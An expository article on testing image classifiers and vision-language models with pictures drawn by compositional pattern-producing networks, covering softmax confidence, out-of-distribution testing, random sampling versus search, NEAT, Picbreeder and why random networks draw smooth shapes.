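# Testing vision models with images from compositional pattern-producing networks

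## Why test a vision model with pictures made from scratch

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network of simple functions that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so each network draws one picture. With random parameters and no training images, it draws bands, blobs and symmetrical shapes that are neither photographs nor random noise.

Researchers show pictures made from scratch to vision models, which are programs fitted to large collections of images, to see how the models behave on input unlike those collections. In the best-known early case, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved patterns that people could not recognise but a model labelled with near certainty. Gupta, Adami and Dolson got the same kind of error from newer models in *SPOOF* (2025).

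### What the models take in and return

An image classifier takes in a picture as an array of numbers, usually three per pixel, and returns one score for each label on a fixed list. For ImageNet, the collection behind most of the experiments in this field, the list has 1,000 labels and about 1.3 million photographs serve as training examples. The scores can be any real numbers. A last step called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

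$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The probability $p_k$ is the classifier's confidence in label $k$. When no label is named, the classifier's confidence on a picture means the largest of the $K$ probabilities.

Suppose a classifier with three labels, cat, dog and boat, gives a picture scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the confidences are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the cat score rises to 6 and the others stay the same, confidence in "cat" rises to 99.1%. Subtracting 10 from all three scores doesn't change the confidences, because the same factor cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction. Confidence therefore measures how far one label's score is above the others. A picture with little to support any label can still get 99% confidence if the other labels' scores are far enough below the highest,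 and a classifier without a "none of these" label must divide the full 100% among the labels it has.

Vision-language models relate images to text, and most follow one of two common designs. CLIP-type models convert a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and return a similarity score for the pair. Allgeuer, Ahrens and Wermter (2024) point out in *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* that such a model can name what is in a picture only if someone first supplies all the candidate names. Generative models take in a picture, usually with a question, and write their answer freely. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) used both designs on CPPN pictures in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, with one model comparing each picture with 1,824 object names and another writing one-sentence captions.

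A fluent caption is not enough to show that a model used the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites work in which vision-language models gave confident and often correct answers to questions about an image they had not been given. To attribute a description to a picture, a tester needs to know what the model would have written without it.

An image generator does the reverse of a vision model. It takes in a text prompt, usually with some random numbers, and returns a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models. In *My lab mate, Jackson Dean, has been doing some really fun research*, a social-media thread about CPPN art, ngaylinn explains that a diffusion model adjusts an image of static step by step until it is statistically similar to the training images, whereas a CPPN has no such target.

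### What a held-out test set measures

Statisticians treat a model's training images as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution. Nobody can write this distribution down. For ImageNet, it is whatever came from searching the web for certain keywords and having people check the results. Researchers usually test a classifier on images they set aside at random from the collection before training. These images come from the same distribution as the training images, so accuracy on them is a good estimate of accuracy on further images of the same kind.

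Accuracy on a test set drawn from the training distribution puts almost no constraint on how a classifier behaves elsewhere. Suppose two classifiers disagree on every picture in a region that has a one-in-a-million probability under the training distribution, and agree on all other pictures. Their true accuracies differ by at most one in a million. A test set of 50,000 images, the usual size for ImageNet, has about a 5% chance of containing even one picture from that region.

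In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned only where the objects were. At least three rules fit the original images equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no number of test images from the same source could have shown which one the network had learned. The same paper describes a pneumonia detector that worked on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible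 on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

A more accurate classifier is not reliably better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 classifiers that had the same architecture and training set (ImageNet) but different training recipes. They applied 21 methods for flagging unfamiliar images and measured the chance that a familiar image scores as more familiar than an unfamiliar one. Over all models and methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.04. The correlation was 0.38 among models up to the accuracy of the standard recipe (76.19%) and −0.08 from there upwards.

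Holding the architecture fixed isolates the effect of the training recipe, but it also limits the conclusion to that architecture. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) varied architecture and training data as well. When they flagged unfamiliar pictures by low confidence alone, errors fell roughly in line with rising accuracy, but this pattern disappeared when they used the best flagging method for each model. Accuracy is therefore sometimes a useful hint, but how to interpret it depends on what else varies between the models, so it is a poor replacement for testing on unfamiliar pictures directly.

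### Corruptions, new objects and noise

The mildest way to test a model outside its training distribution is to distort a photograph. ImageNet-C, the standard dataset for this, adds distortions such as blur, noise and weather effects to ImageNet images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such images are now barely outside the training distribution, because models train on images scraped from the web, many of which are blurred or noisy. They created six stranger distortions, including a mosaic of small unrelated pictures and a version of the image cut into bent vertical strips. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people on these, and the best models matched or beat the best people.

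Each of those pictures still contains an object and has a correct label, so the test is easy to score. It shows whether a model can find the dog in a damaged picture, but not what the model does when there is no object to find.

Photographs of objects that are missing from the label list come closer. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled 5,879 of them in 64 categories and checked each one by eye for anything on ImageNet's list. In random samples of 400 images from two earlier collections, more than half showed an ImageNet object, so a classifier was marked wrong for recognising it. On the clean set, one of the strongest combinations of model and flagging method accepted 98% of photographs of the Galápagos fur seal as familiar, usually confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of photographs of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

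These are real errors, but a person in a hurry might make some of them. The images are also ordinary photographs in every other respect, with natural light, a camera's depth of field and a subject in a setting, so testing with them won't reveal that a model depends on those regularities. Someone also has to pick the categories, and Bitterwolf and colleagues concede that there is no way to sample at random from the concepts a model might meet.

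Pixel noise is the opposite extreme. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) drew every colour value of a 448-by-448 image independently, so neighbouring pixels were unrelated and any pattern in a model's response had to come from the model. They tested networks that learn from unlabelled images and convert each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, called its features. In two recent families, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the features of pure noise formed grids and smooth waves across the image. The few directions in feature space that carried these patterns also accounted for most of the variation in the features of ordinary photographs, 53% in the mid-sized DINOv2 model and 65% in its DINOv3 counterpart. Scaling those directions down made both models much better at picking out objects.

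That result is a good argument for artificial test pictures in general, because a picture with no content exposed a defect that mattered on photographs. But noise also has no edges, regions or shapes, so it cannot show how a model responds to a shape that belongs to no object. Plain black, white and grey images, which Bitterwolf and colleagues include among 17 synthetic checks, have the same limitation. They are still worth running, because on one classifier, two of the more sophisticated flagging methods accepted every black image as familiar, while a method using only the classifier's confidence rejected them all.

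CPPN pictures contain edges, regions and repetition, the kinds of structure a vision model's internal features respond to, but no photographed object. As a result, they have no correct label to check the model's answer against.

### Drawing at random and searching

An experimenter can use a CPPN in two ways. The simpler is to render unselected pictures from random parameters and record the model's output for every one. The other is to produce selected pictures by starting with random ones, mutating them, keeping those that a person or a model chooses, and repeating. The selection need not favor high confidence. For example, Earle and colleagues had vision-language models choose parents from batches of 15 pictures for 20 generations, with no goal beyond the models' own choices.

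A set of randomly generated pictures can become a selected set without any mutation. *Navigating Neural Fields with Vision-Language Models* generates pictures from random networks, has a vision-language model choose between them in pairs, and keeps those that survive several rounds. Each survivor came from a random draw, but as a group they no longer represent what random drawing produces. The same is true of a few striking examples chosen for a figure.

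Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, supply the terms for saying what each use can establish. Fix a recipe $p$ for drawing pictures, and fix what counts as a failure, for instance confidence above 99% in any label. The failure rate is then

$$I = \Pr_{x \sim p}\,(\text{the model fails on } x)$$

We can estimate $I$ from unselected pictures. If 30 out of 1,000 random pictures produce a failure, the failure rate for that recipe is about 3%, give or take one percentage point. A search that ends in a failing picture shows that such a picture exists but doesn't measure the rate.

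A random sample and a search can seem to contradict each other even when both results are right. Suppose a model fails on one random picture in a million. A sample of 1,000 random pictures will then contain no failures 99.9% of the time. Two million random pictures, as many as Gupta and colleagues evaluated in one run of the original CPPN search, would contain at least one failure 86% of the time. A search that breeds from its best pictures so far will usually do better than random sampling. One laboratory could therefore report no failures while another reported many absurd mistakes by the same model.

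Finding no failures also means something different in each use. For a random sample, a simple calculation shows how much the result rules out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. If the true failure rate were 1%, 299 independent trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. So 299 pictures without a failure are decent evidence that the rate is below 1%, but almost no evidence about a rate of one in a million. There is no such formula for an unsuccessful search. When an attack finds no failure, "we have no idea whether one will be found" later, according to *Get Global Guarantees* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about teams hired to find faults in AI systems, and adds that what they find depends on who is on the team, their instructions and how many rounds they get.

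Evidence from a neighbouring problem suggests that the difference matters in practice. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 classifiers and tested each on small changes to its input, some found by searching for the most damaging change and others made at random. Training against the most damaging changes usually improved performance on both kinds. Training against random changes improved performance on those but helped less with the most damaging ones. A model can therefore become more reliable on typical odd inputs and still fail on those found by a deliberate search.

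A search can also estimate a rate, though it takes extra work. Webb and colleagues use a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which draws a batch of inputs from the recipe and records the fraction that score above a low threshold. It then generates a new batch that follows the recipe's distribution among inputs above that threshold, raises the threshold and repeats. The product of the fractions is the estimated rate, so six rounds in which one input in ten passes give an estimate of one in a million. An ordinary evolutionary search also raises the threshold, but its later generations descend from a few lucky ancestors and no longer follow the recipe's distribution, so multiplying their fractions would not estimate the rate.

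Even a well-measured rate depends on how the test is set up as much as on the model. Kaur stresses this about safety tests, where changing the procedure or the scoring rule changes the result even though the model stays the same. With CPPNs, choosing different functions or a wider spread of random weights produces different pictures and quite possibly a different rate.

The project that ngaylinn describes uses both methods in turn. Jackson Dean shows random CPPN pictures to a vision-language model "like Rorschach tests", then evolves each picture to make the model more confident of its answer. Some of the evolved pictures resemble what the model reports, such as pink blobs that pass for flamingos, and others look nothing like it. ngaylinn concludes from this that "as soon as we venture beyond its training data, the illusion is broken". The evolved pictures support a narrower claim, that a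 search can find pictures beyond the training data for which the model's answers don't make sense to people. "As soon as" is a claim about how often that happens, and only a count across all the random pictures from the first step could support it.

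## How a compositional pattern-producing network makes a picture

To draw a picture with a CPPN, a program lays a grid over a square, calls the network's function once for each grid point and paints that pixel the colour that comes back. The usual inputs are the horizontal coordinate $x$, the vertical coordinate $y$, the distance $d$ from the centre of the picture, and a constant 1. A grey picture needs a single output:

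$$\text{brightness} = f(x, y, d, 1), \qquad d = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

The network needs three outputs to make a colour picture, usually hue, saturation and brightness. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) preferred these to red, green and blue because brightness alone defines a picture's outlines, so its shapes and colours can change separately.

The way a program converts the network's raw outputs to colours affects what people see. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for Picbreeder, a website where people bred CPPN pictures. Both coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies $d$ by 1.4. It keeps only the fractional part of the hue, clips the saturation to the range from 0 to 1, and takes the absolute value of the brightness before clipping that as well. Hue runs round a circle that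 starts and ends at red, so dropping the whole number causes no visible jump. Taking the absolute value of the brightness produces a black line, with lighter areas on both sides, wherever the raw brightness crosses zero. For their grey pictures, Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used the reverse convention, in which an output of zero is white, so the same network would draw a white line there.

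The function doesn't refer to pixels, so a program can draw the same picture at any resolution by choosing a finer or coarser grid. A picture 1,000 pixels wide has the same colour at $x = 0.5$ as one 50 pixels wide. The larger picture takes 400 times as many calls to the function, but the network doesn't change. A finer grid gives smoother edges but no new content, which Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, compare to enlarging a vector drawing.

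### What the nodes contribute

Each node in a CPPN multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results and applies one simple function to the sum $z$. A CPPN uses several different functions across its nodes, whereas an ordinary neural network typically uses the same one at every node.

| Node function | Formula | What it adds to a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $e^{-z^2}$ | Mirror symmetry, from a peak that falls away equally on both sides |
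| Sine | $\sin z$ | Repetition at regular intervals |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | A soft edge between dark and light, which sharpens as the weights grow |
| Identity (linear) | $z$ | An even gradient |

Picbreeder rescales the Gaussian and the sigmoid to run from −1 to 1 without changing their shapes. The distance input $d$ makes these effects circular, so a Gaussian of $d$ produces a soft disc and a sine of $d$ produces a set of rings.

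"Compositional" refers to feeding one function's output into another. If $x$ reaches the output only through a Gaussian centred on zero, the whole picture has mirror symmetry, whatever functions come after the Gaussian. Schrum, Volz and Risi (2020) add in *CPPN2GAN* that combining functions such as sine and Gaussian gives repetition with variation, as in the fingers of a hand.

### A picture worked out by hand

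Take a CPPN with two nodes between its inputs and its output:

$$b(x, y) = \sigma\!\left(4e^{-(2x)^2} + 2\sin(3\pi y) - 3\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The input $x$ goes to a Gaussian node with weight 2, and $y$ goes to a sine node with weight $3\pi$. The output node is a sigmoid that receives the Gaussian with weight 4, the sine with weight 2 and the constant input with weight −3. The distance input is not connected, so the picture depends on five weights.

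At the centre of the picture the Gaussian is 1 and the sine is 0, so the sum is 4 + 0 − 3 = 1 and the brightness is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. The same arithmetic at four more points gives:

| Position $(x, y)$ | Gaussian term | Sine term | Sum, with the −3 | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.47 | 0.00 | −1.53 | 0.18 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1.47 | 0.00 | −1.53 | 0.18 |
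| (0, 1/6) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| (0, 5/6) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The points at $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$ have the same brightness because $x$ appears in the formula only squared, which removes its sign. The left half of the picture therefore mirrors the right. The points at $y = 1/6$ and $y = 5/6$ match because $3\pi y$ differs between them by $2\pi$, one full cycle of the sine. The pattern repeats every two-thirds of a unit, or three times in a picture two units tall. Halfway between those two points, at $y = 1/2$, the sine is −1 and the brightness drops to 0.27. The picture shows a column of three bright blobs, each wider than it is tall, with a sliver of a fourth at the bottom edge.

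If the Gaussian node receives $d$ instead of $x$, this exact repetition becomes repetition with variation, because the blobs get dimmer with distance from the centre of the picture. The brightness is then 0.93 at the point $y = 1/6$ and 0.32 at the point $y = 5/6$, although the sine term is the same at both.

### Direct and indirect encoding

A direct encoding stores a grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels as 65,536 separate numbers, so changing one number changes one pixel. The five weights above are an indirect encoding of the same picture. Each weight affects many pixels together, and no adjustment of the five can change a single pixel alone. For example, raising the −3 to −1 increases the brightness at the centre from 0.73 to 0.95, and at both (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) from 0.18 to 0.62.

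A CPPN with enough nodes can approximate any picture as closely as one likes, but indirect encoding changes which pictures are easy to reach. Secretan and colleagues cite a calculation that there are more than $10^{1{,}444{,}943}$ possible colour pictures of 500 by 400 pixels, and almost all of them look like static. A search that changes pixels one at a time therefore mostly produces static, whereas even a small random CPPN draws shapes, for reasons that depend on the statistics of its weights.

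The idea of encoding pictures this way came from biology. DNA is an indirect encoding, in which tens of thousands of genes describe a body of trillions of cells. In *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, Stanley proposed CPPNs as a model of biological development without a developmental phase. An embryo's cells get information about their position from chemical signals rather than coordinates. These signals grow stronger or weaker along the body, and later signals build on earlier ones to mark out segments and limbs. Most computer models of development simulate this process step by step, with each cell affecting its neighbours.

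A finished chemical gradient is a function of position, so a model can compute that function directly without simulating the process that produced the gradient. A head-to-tail gradient becomes $y$, a signal strongest along the midline becomes a Gaussian of $x$, and a row of segments becomes a sine of $y$. When one signal builds on another, the model applies one function to the output of another, so the order of the functions replaces the order of events in time.

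A CPPN skips the process of growth, so it has no intermediate stages. An embryo can respond to damage halfway through its growth, but a CPPN would need extra inputs and a fresh run to respond to its surroundings. Its pixels also don't influence each other. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours only because their coordinates are similar and the function is smooth.

### How NEAT grows a network

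People rarely choose the wiring of a CPPN themselves. The traditional method is an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, which changes a network's wiring as well as its weights. It stores each network as two lists, one of nodes with their functions and one of connections with their weights. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Create a population of very small random networks. In the standard version the inputs connect directly to the outputs. Picbreeder starts with one node in between and five connections.
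2. Draw every network's picture and select the parents of the next generation, either with a numerical score or by asking a person.
3. Copy the parents, or combine two of them. Every new node or connection receives a serial number when it first appears, and its descendants inherit the number. NEAT uses these numbers to line up the matching parts of two networks with different shapes.
4. Mutate the copies. A mutation can adjust weights, connect two nodes that had no connection, or split an existing connection by inserting a new node with a randomly chosen function.
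5. Return to step 2.

In the worked example, these mutations have very different effects. Raising the Gaussian's outgoing weight from 4 to 5 makes the blobs brighter and somewhat larger but doesn't change their arrangement. Adding a connection from $x$ to the sine node, with weight 1, changes the sine term to $2\sin(3\pi y + x)$. The blobs tilt and the picture loses its mirror symmetry, though it still repeats vertically. The points (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), which used to be equally bright, now have brightnesses of 0.36 and 0.08.

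Splitting a connection can change the picture more. Suppose NEAT inserts a sine node between $x$ and the Gaussian, so that the Gaussian receives $2\sin(2\pi x)$ instead of $2x$. This expression is zero when $x$ is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so the picture now has five columns of blobs, and its edges cut the outer two in half. The brightness at (0.5, 0) rises from 0.18 to 0.73.

Starting with a small network keeps the early search manageable, because a network with five weights has only five numbers to adjust. Each added part gives the search another number to vary, usually on top of a pattern that has already survived selection. When selection uses a numerical score, NEAT also groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species. This gives a new node time to acquire useful weights. Picbreeder has no species, and Kumar and colleagues explain that it doesn't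 need them because people with different tastes already select different kinds of pictures.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder opened to the public in August 2007. Users clicked on the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program bred the next 15 from those. A slider controlled the size of the mutations, and users could freeze the shapes and evolve only the colours. Earle and colleagues later used vision-language models to choose the pictures instead.

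According to Secretan and colleagues, a person working alone usually tires of this and stops after 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder addressed this by letting users publish pictures and letting anyone else branch from them by starting a new session with a copy of a picture's network. The median session behind a published picture lasted 11 generations, but the median published picture had 135 generations of ancestors, most of them bred by earlier users. About 88% of the pictures were branches of others. Their networks averaged 50 nodes and 147 connections, far fewer than the pixels they fill.

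By August 2010 the site held more than 7,500 published pictures, many of them recognisable as faces, fish, birds or landscapes. To see how much of this came from the encoding, Secretan and colleagues bred comparison pictures for similar numbers of generations, selecting at random instead of having people choose. Those pictures had structure, which the encoding supplied, but they resembled nothing familiar. The published pictures' resemblance to objects therefore came from people's choices.

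Relatively few people made most of those choices. One user published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection, and the ten most prolific users produced more than half of the top-rated ones. Anyone who uses Picbreeder's gallery as a set of test pictures is testing with the taste of a small group. The networks behind the gallery have found another use, in work on how neural networks represent what they have learned, by Kumar and colleagues and by Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*

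### Layered networks with random weights

A network grown by NEAT is an irregular graph. Its connections can skip from an input to a late node, and neighbouring nodes can have different functions. Many recent CPPNs instead have a fixed shape, with nodes arranged in layers and every node in a layer connected to every node in the next. The experimenter chooses the number of layers and draws all the weights at random, which gives a picture without any evolution. The experimenter can then keep those weights or adjust them with gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly changes every weight slightly to reduce an error.

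Tesfaldet and colleagues used a network of this kind as their baseline. It has eight layers of 24 nodes, and each node passes on two values, one proportional to the arctangent of its sum and the other to the square of that arctangent. The network has roughly 8,000 weights, over 50 times the number of connections in an average published Picbreeder network. The arctangent gives soft edges, like a sigmoid, and its square is symmetrical about zero, like a Gaussian. Neither function repeats like a sine, so the network lacks Picbreeder's built-in means of making regular stripes or rows of blobs.

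The phrase "a random CPPN picture" can refer to different things. For Secretan and colleagues, it meant a picture from a network that NEAT had grown through many generations of random choices. For others, it means a picture from a fixed layered network whose weights are drawn at random once.

Both forms can draw the same pictures. Kumar and colleagues show how to convert an evolved graph into a layered network that performs the same computation, using extra connections that carry a value unchanged through the layers it used to skip. Gradient descent, however, works much better on the layered form. They took the network behind Picbreeder's best-known picture, a skull, replaced its weights with random ones and tried to recover the picture by gradient descent. All three attempts on the original graph got stuck, while the layered version produced a picture that looked the same as the original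 skull.

### Smoothness and fine detail

The main visual limitation of CPPNs is that fine textures such as fur, gravel and foliage are hard to draw with smooth functions, because colour varies gradually with position. Fine detail requires large weights or many nodes. In the worked example, 100 repetitions from top to bottom would need a weight of $100\pi$ on $y$, far from the values that small mutations of a typical starting network would reach. Tesfaldet and colleagues trained their baseline CPPN to reproduce photographs of textures and found that fine patterns often came out smeared. A picture of a honeycomb was missing a patch of the lattice.

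Their solution, the Fourier-CPPN, changes what the network returns. Instead of a colour, it returns the strengths of a 10-by-10 set of waves for each pixel, and the program adds up the waves to get the colour. For one colour channel, with $x$ and $y$ in pixels,

$$I(x, y) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{u=0}^{9} \sum_{v=0}^{9} F_{xy}[u, v]\, e^{2\pi i (ux + vy)/10}$$

where $F_{xy}[u,v]$ is the strength of wave $(u, v)$ at that pixel and the program keeps the real part of the sum. The strengths still vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, but the waves themselves can be fine, so a region with constant strengths has a repeating texture instead of a flat colour. An ordinary CPPN is the special case with a single wave of zero frequency.

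On the texture photographs, the Fourier version reduced the average error by about a third, from 160,000 to 107,000. The error measures how much the internal features that an image classifier computes differ between the two pictures. Gradient descent was minimising this same error, so the drop shows a better fit, but not that the pictures look a third better to people. The method also makes the texture visibly repeat like tiles, every 10 pixels in each direction, wherever the network's output is constant.

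Images from an ordinary CPPN with modest weights therefore mostly test how a vision model responds to outlines, regions and gradients, and test its response to fine texture much less.

### Reaching a chosen picture

Producing an interesting picture with a CPPN is much easier than producing a particular one. Woolley and Stanley demonstrated this using six greyscale pictures from Picbreeder as targets. They replaced the human user with a score for similarity to the target, based on the brightness of each pixel and the change from each pixel to the next. They ran the same version of NEAT 20 times per target, with 150 pictures per generation for up to 30,000 generations.

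| Target picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in the original network | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 |

Even the successful runs were inefficient. The networks that reproduced the simplest picture had 23 connections on average, compared with five in the original network. The only run that reproduced the eye took 4,840 generations.

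Woolley and Stanley think the problem is searching for a target at all. The ancestors of the skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and selecting images for their resemblance to a skull would have eliminated them. On this view, a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the search less likely to succeed, because it would give such ancestors even lower scores.

The argument explains why the runs got stuck, but the comparison with Picbreeder makes their failure seem more surprising than it is. The skull's line of descent involved only about 1,100 pictures (74 generations of 15), against 4.5 million in each failed run, but nobody on Picbreeder was trying to breed that skull. It was one of thousands of results, and the 1,100 excludes all the sessions that produced other pictures. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible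 even for a person. A search guided by a classifier's confidence has an easier task than these runs did, because it can accept any picture that the classifier gives the target label.

Later work suggests that much of the trouble lay in the search method. In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney tried to reproduce five pictures, four of them from Picbreeder, with several versions of NEAT. Scoring by pixel differences gave simple, blurry images. They then compared the features a trained vision network computes from the target and the evolved image, a score that agrees better with human judgements of similarity. On this scale, where 1 is a perfect match, ordinary NEAT reached 0.44 after 200 generations. Its images usually had the right general shape but little detail.

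Adjusting the weights by gradient descent after every mutation raised the score to 0.62. To counter smoothness, Dean and Cheney also tried adding fine waves to the network's inputs, whereas the Fourier-CPPN has waves at its output. The extra inputs alone lowered the score slightly, to 0.43, but with gradient descent they raised it to 0.71. Gradient descent requires many more evaluations of each network, so Dean and Cheney gave the versions without it 6,500 generations to compensate, but those versions still reached only about 0.5.

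This counts against the strong form of Woolley and Stanley's claim, since a search with a fixed target came much closer once it had a better way to set the weights. Woolley and Stanley's own preliminary test also counts against it. When they supplied the correct wiring for the simplest picture and left NEAT to find only the five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 14 when it had to find both. Kumar and colleagues had similar help when they recovered the skull by gradient descent, because their layered network took its shape from one that already drew the skull. Without such help, the problem is only partly solved. Dean and Cheney's best version captured outlines and some details, but every version they tried failed to reproduce one of their targets, a dolphin.

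## Why random networks draw shapes instead of static

Which random pictures are likely depends on the sampler, the procedure that turns random numbers into a picture. If a sampler draws each pixel's brightness independently and uniformly, all pictures are equally likely, and the result almost always looks like static because almost all possible pictures do. A CPPN sampler instead draws a network's weights, and sometimes its wiring and the functions at its nodes, which together determine the pixels.

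CPPN samplers differ considerably. Earle and colleagues begin with small networks whose hidden nodes each get a sigmoid, sine, cosine or identity function at random. They also connect the brightness output to hue and saturation, so the colours of a new picture tend to follow its light and dark areas. Dean and Cheney begin with no hidden nodes and 1% of the possible connections, so their first pictures show little. The public program *CPPN*, by neale, lets the user set the depth, width, node functions and a scaling factor. It saves the random seed with every image so other people can reproduce it.

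People usually adjust these settings by eye. The blog post *Abstract Art with ML* describes drawing weights from a normal distribution whose variance the author could adjust "to my taste". Even if nobody selects among the pictures such a program produces, someone has already chosen the sampler's settings.

### Two neighbouring pixels

In the simplest case, a single node computes $\sin(w \cdot p + b)$, where $p = (x, y)$ is the pixel's position, $w$ is a pair of weights and $b$ is a constant. The node draws parallel stripes. The weights set the stripes' direction and spacing, and $b$ shifts them sideways. To make the node random, $b$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to $2\pi$, and both weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$.

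Now compare the values at two positions $p$ and $q$, a distance $d$ apart, over many random draws of the node. Each value has mean 0 and variance ½. A standard identity splits their product in two:

$$\sin(w \cdot p + b)\,\sin(w \cdot q + b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w \cdot (p - q)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w \cdot (p + q) + 2b\big)$$

The last term averages to zero because $b$ covers a full period. In the other term, $w \cdot (p - q)$ is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $s \times d$, and the average cosine of such a variable is $e^{-s^2 d^2/2}$. Dividing by the variance of ½ leaves the correlation:

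$$\rho(d) = e^{-s^2 d^2 / 2}$$

Adding up many independent nodes doesn't change this result, since every node has the same correlation, but stripes in many directions combine into blobs. Rahimi and Recht used the same identity in reverse in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. They wanted this bell-shaped curve for a learning algorithm, and used random sine waves to approximate it with little computation.

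On a picture 256 pixels wide that spans −1 to 1, adjacent pixels are 1/128 apart, which gives these values for a sum of many sine nodes:

| $s$ | Correlation of adjacent pixels | Correlation across the full width | Distance at which correlation falls to 0.61 | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 1,280 pixels | Almost one shade |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.14 | 128 pixels | Broad gradients |
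| 5 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 26 pixels | Soft blobs |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 1.3 pixels | Fine grain |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.3 pixels | Static |

For independent pixel noise, the correlation is 0 at every distance.

Random networks draw shapes when their function changes little over the width of one pixel and a lot over the width of the picture. *Abstract Art with ML* attributes the smooth look of CPPN pictures to the network being continuous, so that two very close points get similar values. Continuity is only part of the explanation, because all five of these networks are continuous, including the one that draws static.

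### Weight scale and depth

In a deeper network, further functions act on the first layer's stripes. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens to two nearby inputs as they pass through many wide layers with random weights. On average, each layer multiplies the squared difference between them by

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(h)^2\big]$$

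where $h$ is the sum arriving at a node, $\phi'$ is the slope of the node's function, and $\sigma_w^2/N$ is the variance of each weight in a layer with $N$ inputs. Larger weights raise $\chi$. If it is below 1, neighbouring pixels become more alike with every layer, and a deep enough network draws a blank picture. If it is above 1, they drift apart, and with large weights and many layers the picture approaches static. Poole and colleagues tested the theory on networks of tanh nodes (a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1), where the correlations took about 20 layers to settle. Layered CPPNs usually have fewer than that, so they tend to stop while there is still something to see.

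The multiplier also determines how intricate the shapes are. In *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) studied contours, the lines along which a network's output is constant, like the height lines on a map. They proved that for smooth node functions and infinitely wide layers, the expected total length of a contour after $L$ layers is proportional to $\chi^{L/2}$. With $\chi = 1.5$, ten layers make the contours 7.6 times as long, and with $\chi = 0.5$ they shrink them to 3% of their length. The proof uses inputs on a sphere rather than a flat square, which changes the constants but not the reason for the growth.

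### Random architectures compared with photographs

Khajehabdollahi, Martius and Levina (2021), in *Assessing aesthetics of generated abstract images using correlation structure*, measured these effects in CPPN pictures. They varied the number of layers (3, 5 or 10), the total number of nodes (100, 250 or 500) and how the nodes were spread across the layers, which gave 882 architectures. They drew every weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the hidden nodes computed $\tanh(z^3)$, which is nearly flat around zero and then rises steeply. They generated 40 pictures per architecture, 35,280 in all, at 512 by 512 pixels. For each picture, they calculated how the correlation between the brightness of two pixels depends on the distance between them.

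The number of layers mattered most. In pictures from deeper networks, the correlation between pixels fell faster with distance, and the pictures had sharp edges and fractal-like patterns. For a given number of layers, more nodes also made the correlation fall faster and the patterns smaller and noisier. Part of the effect of adding nodes probably comes from the weights. With weights of standard deviation 1, a node that adds up 100 inputs of similar size typically receives a sum twice as large as a node that adds up 25. Extra nodes therefore act like larger weights, unless the sampler shrinks the weights to compensate.

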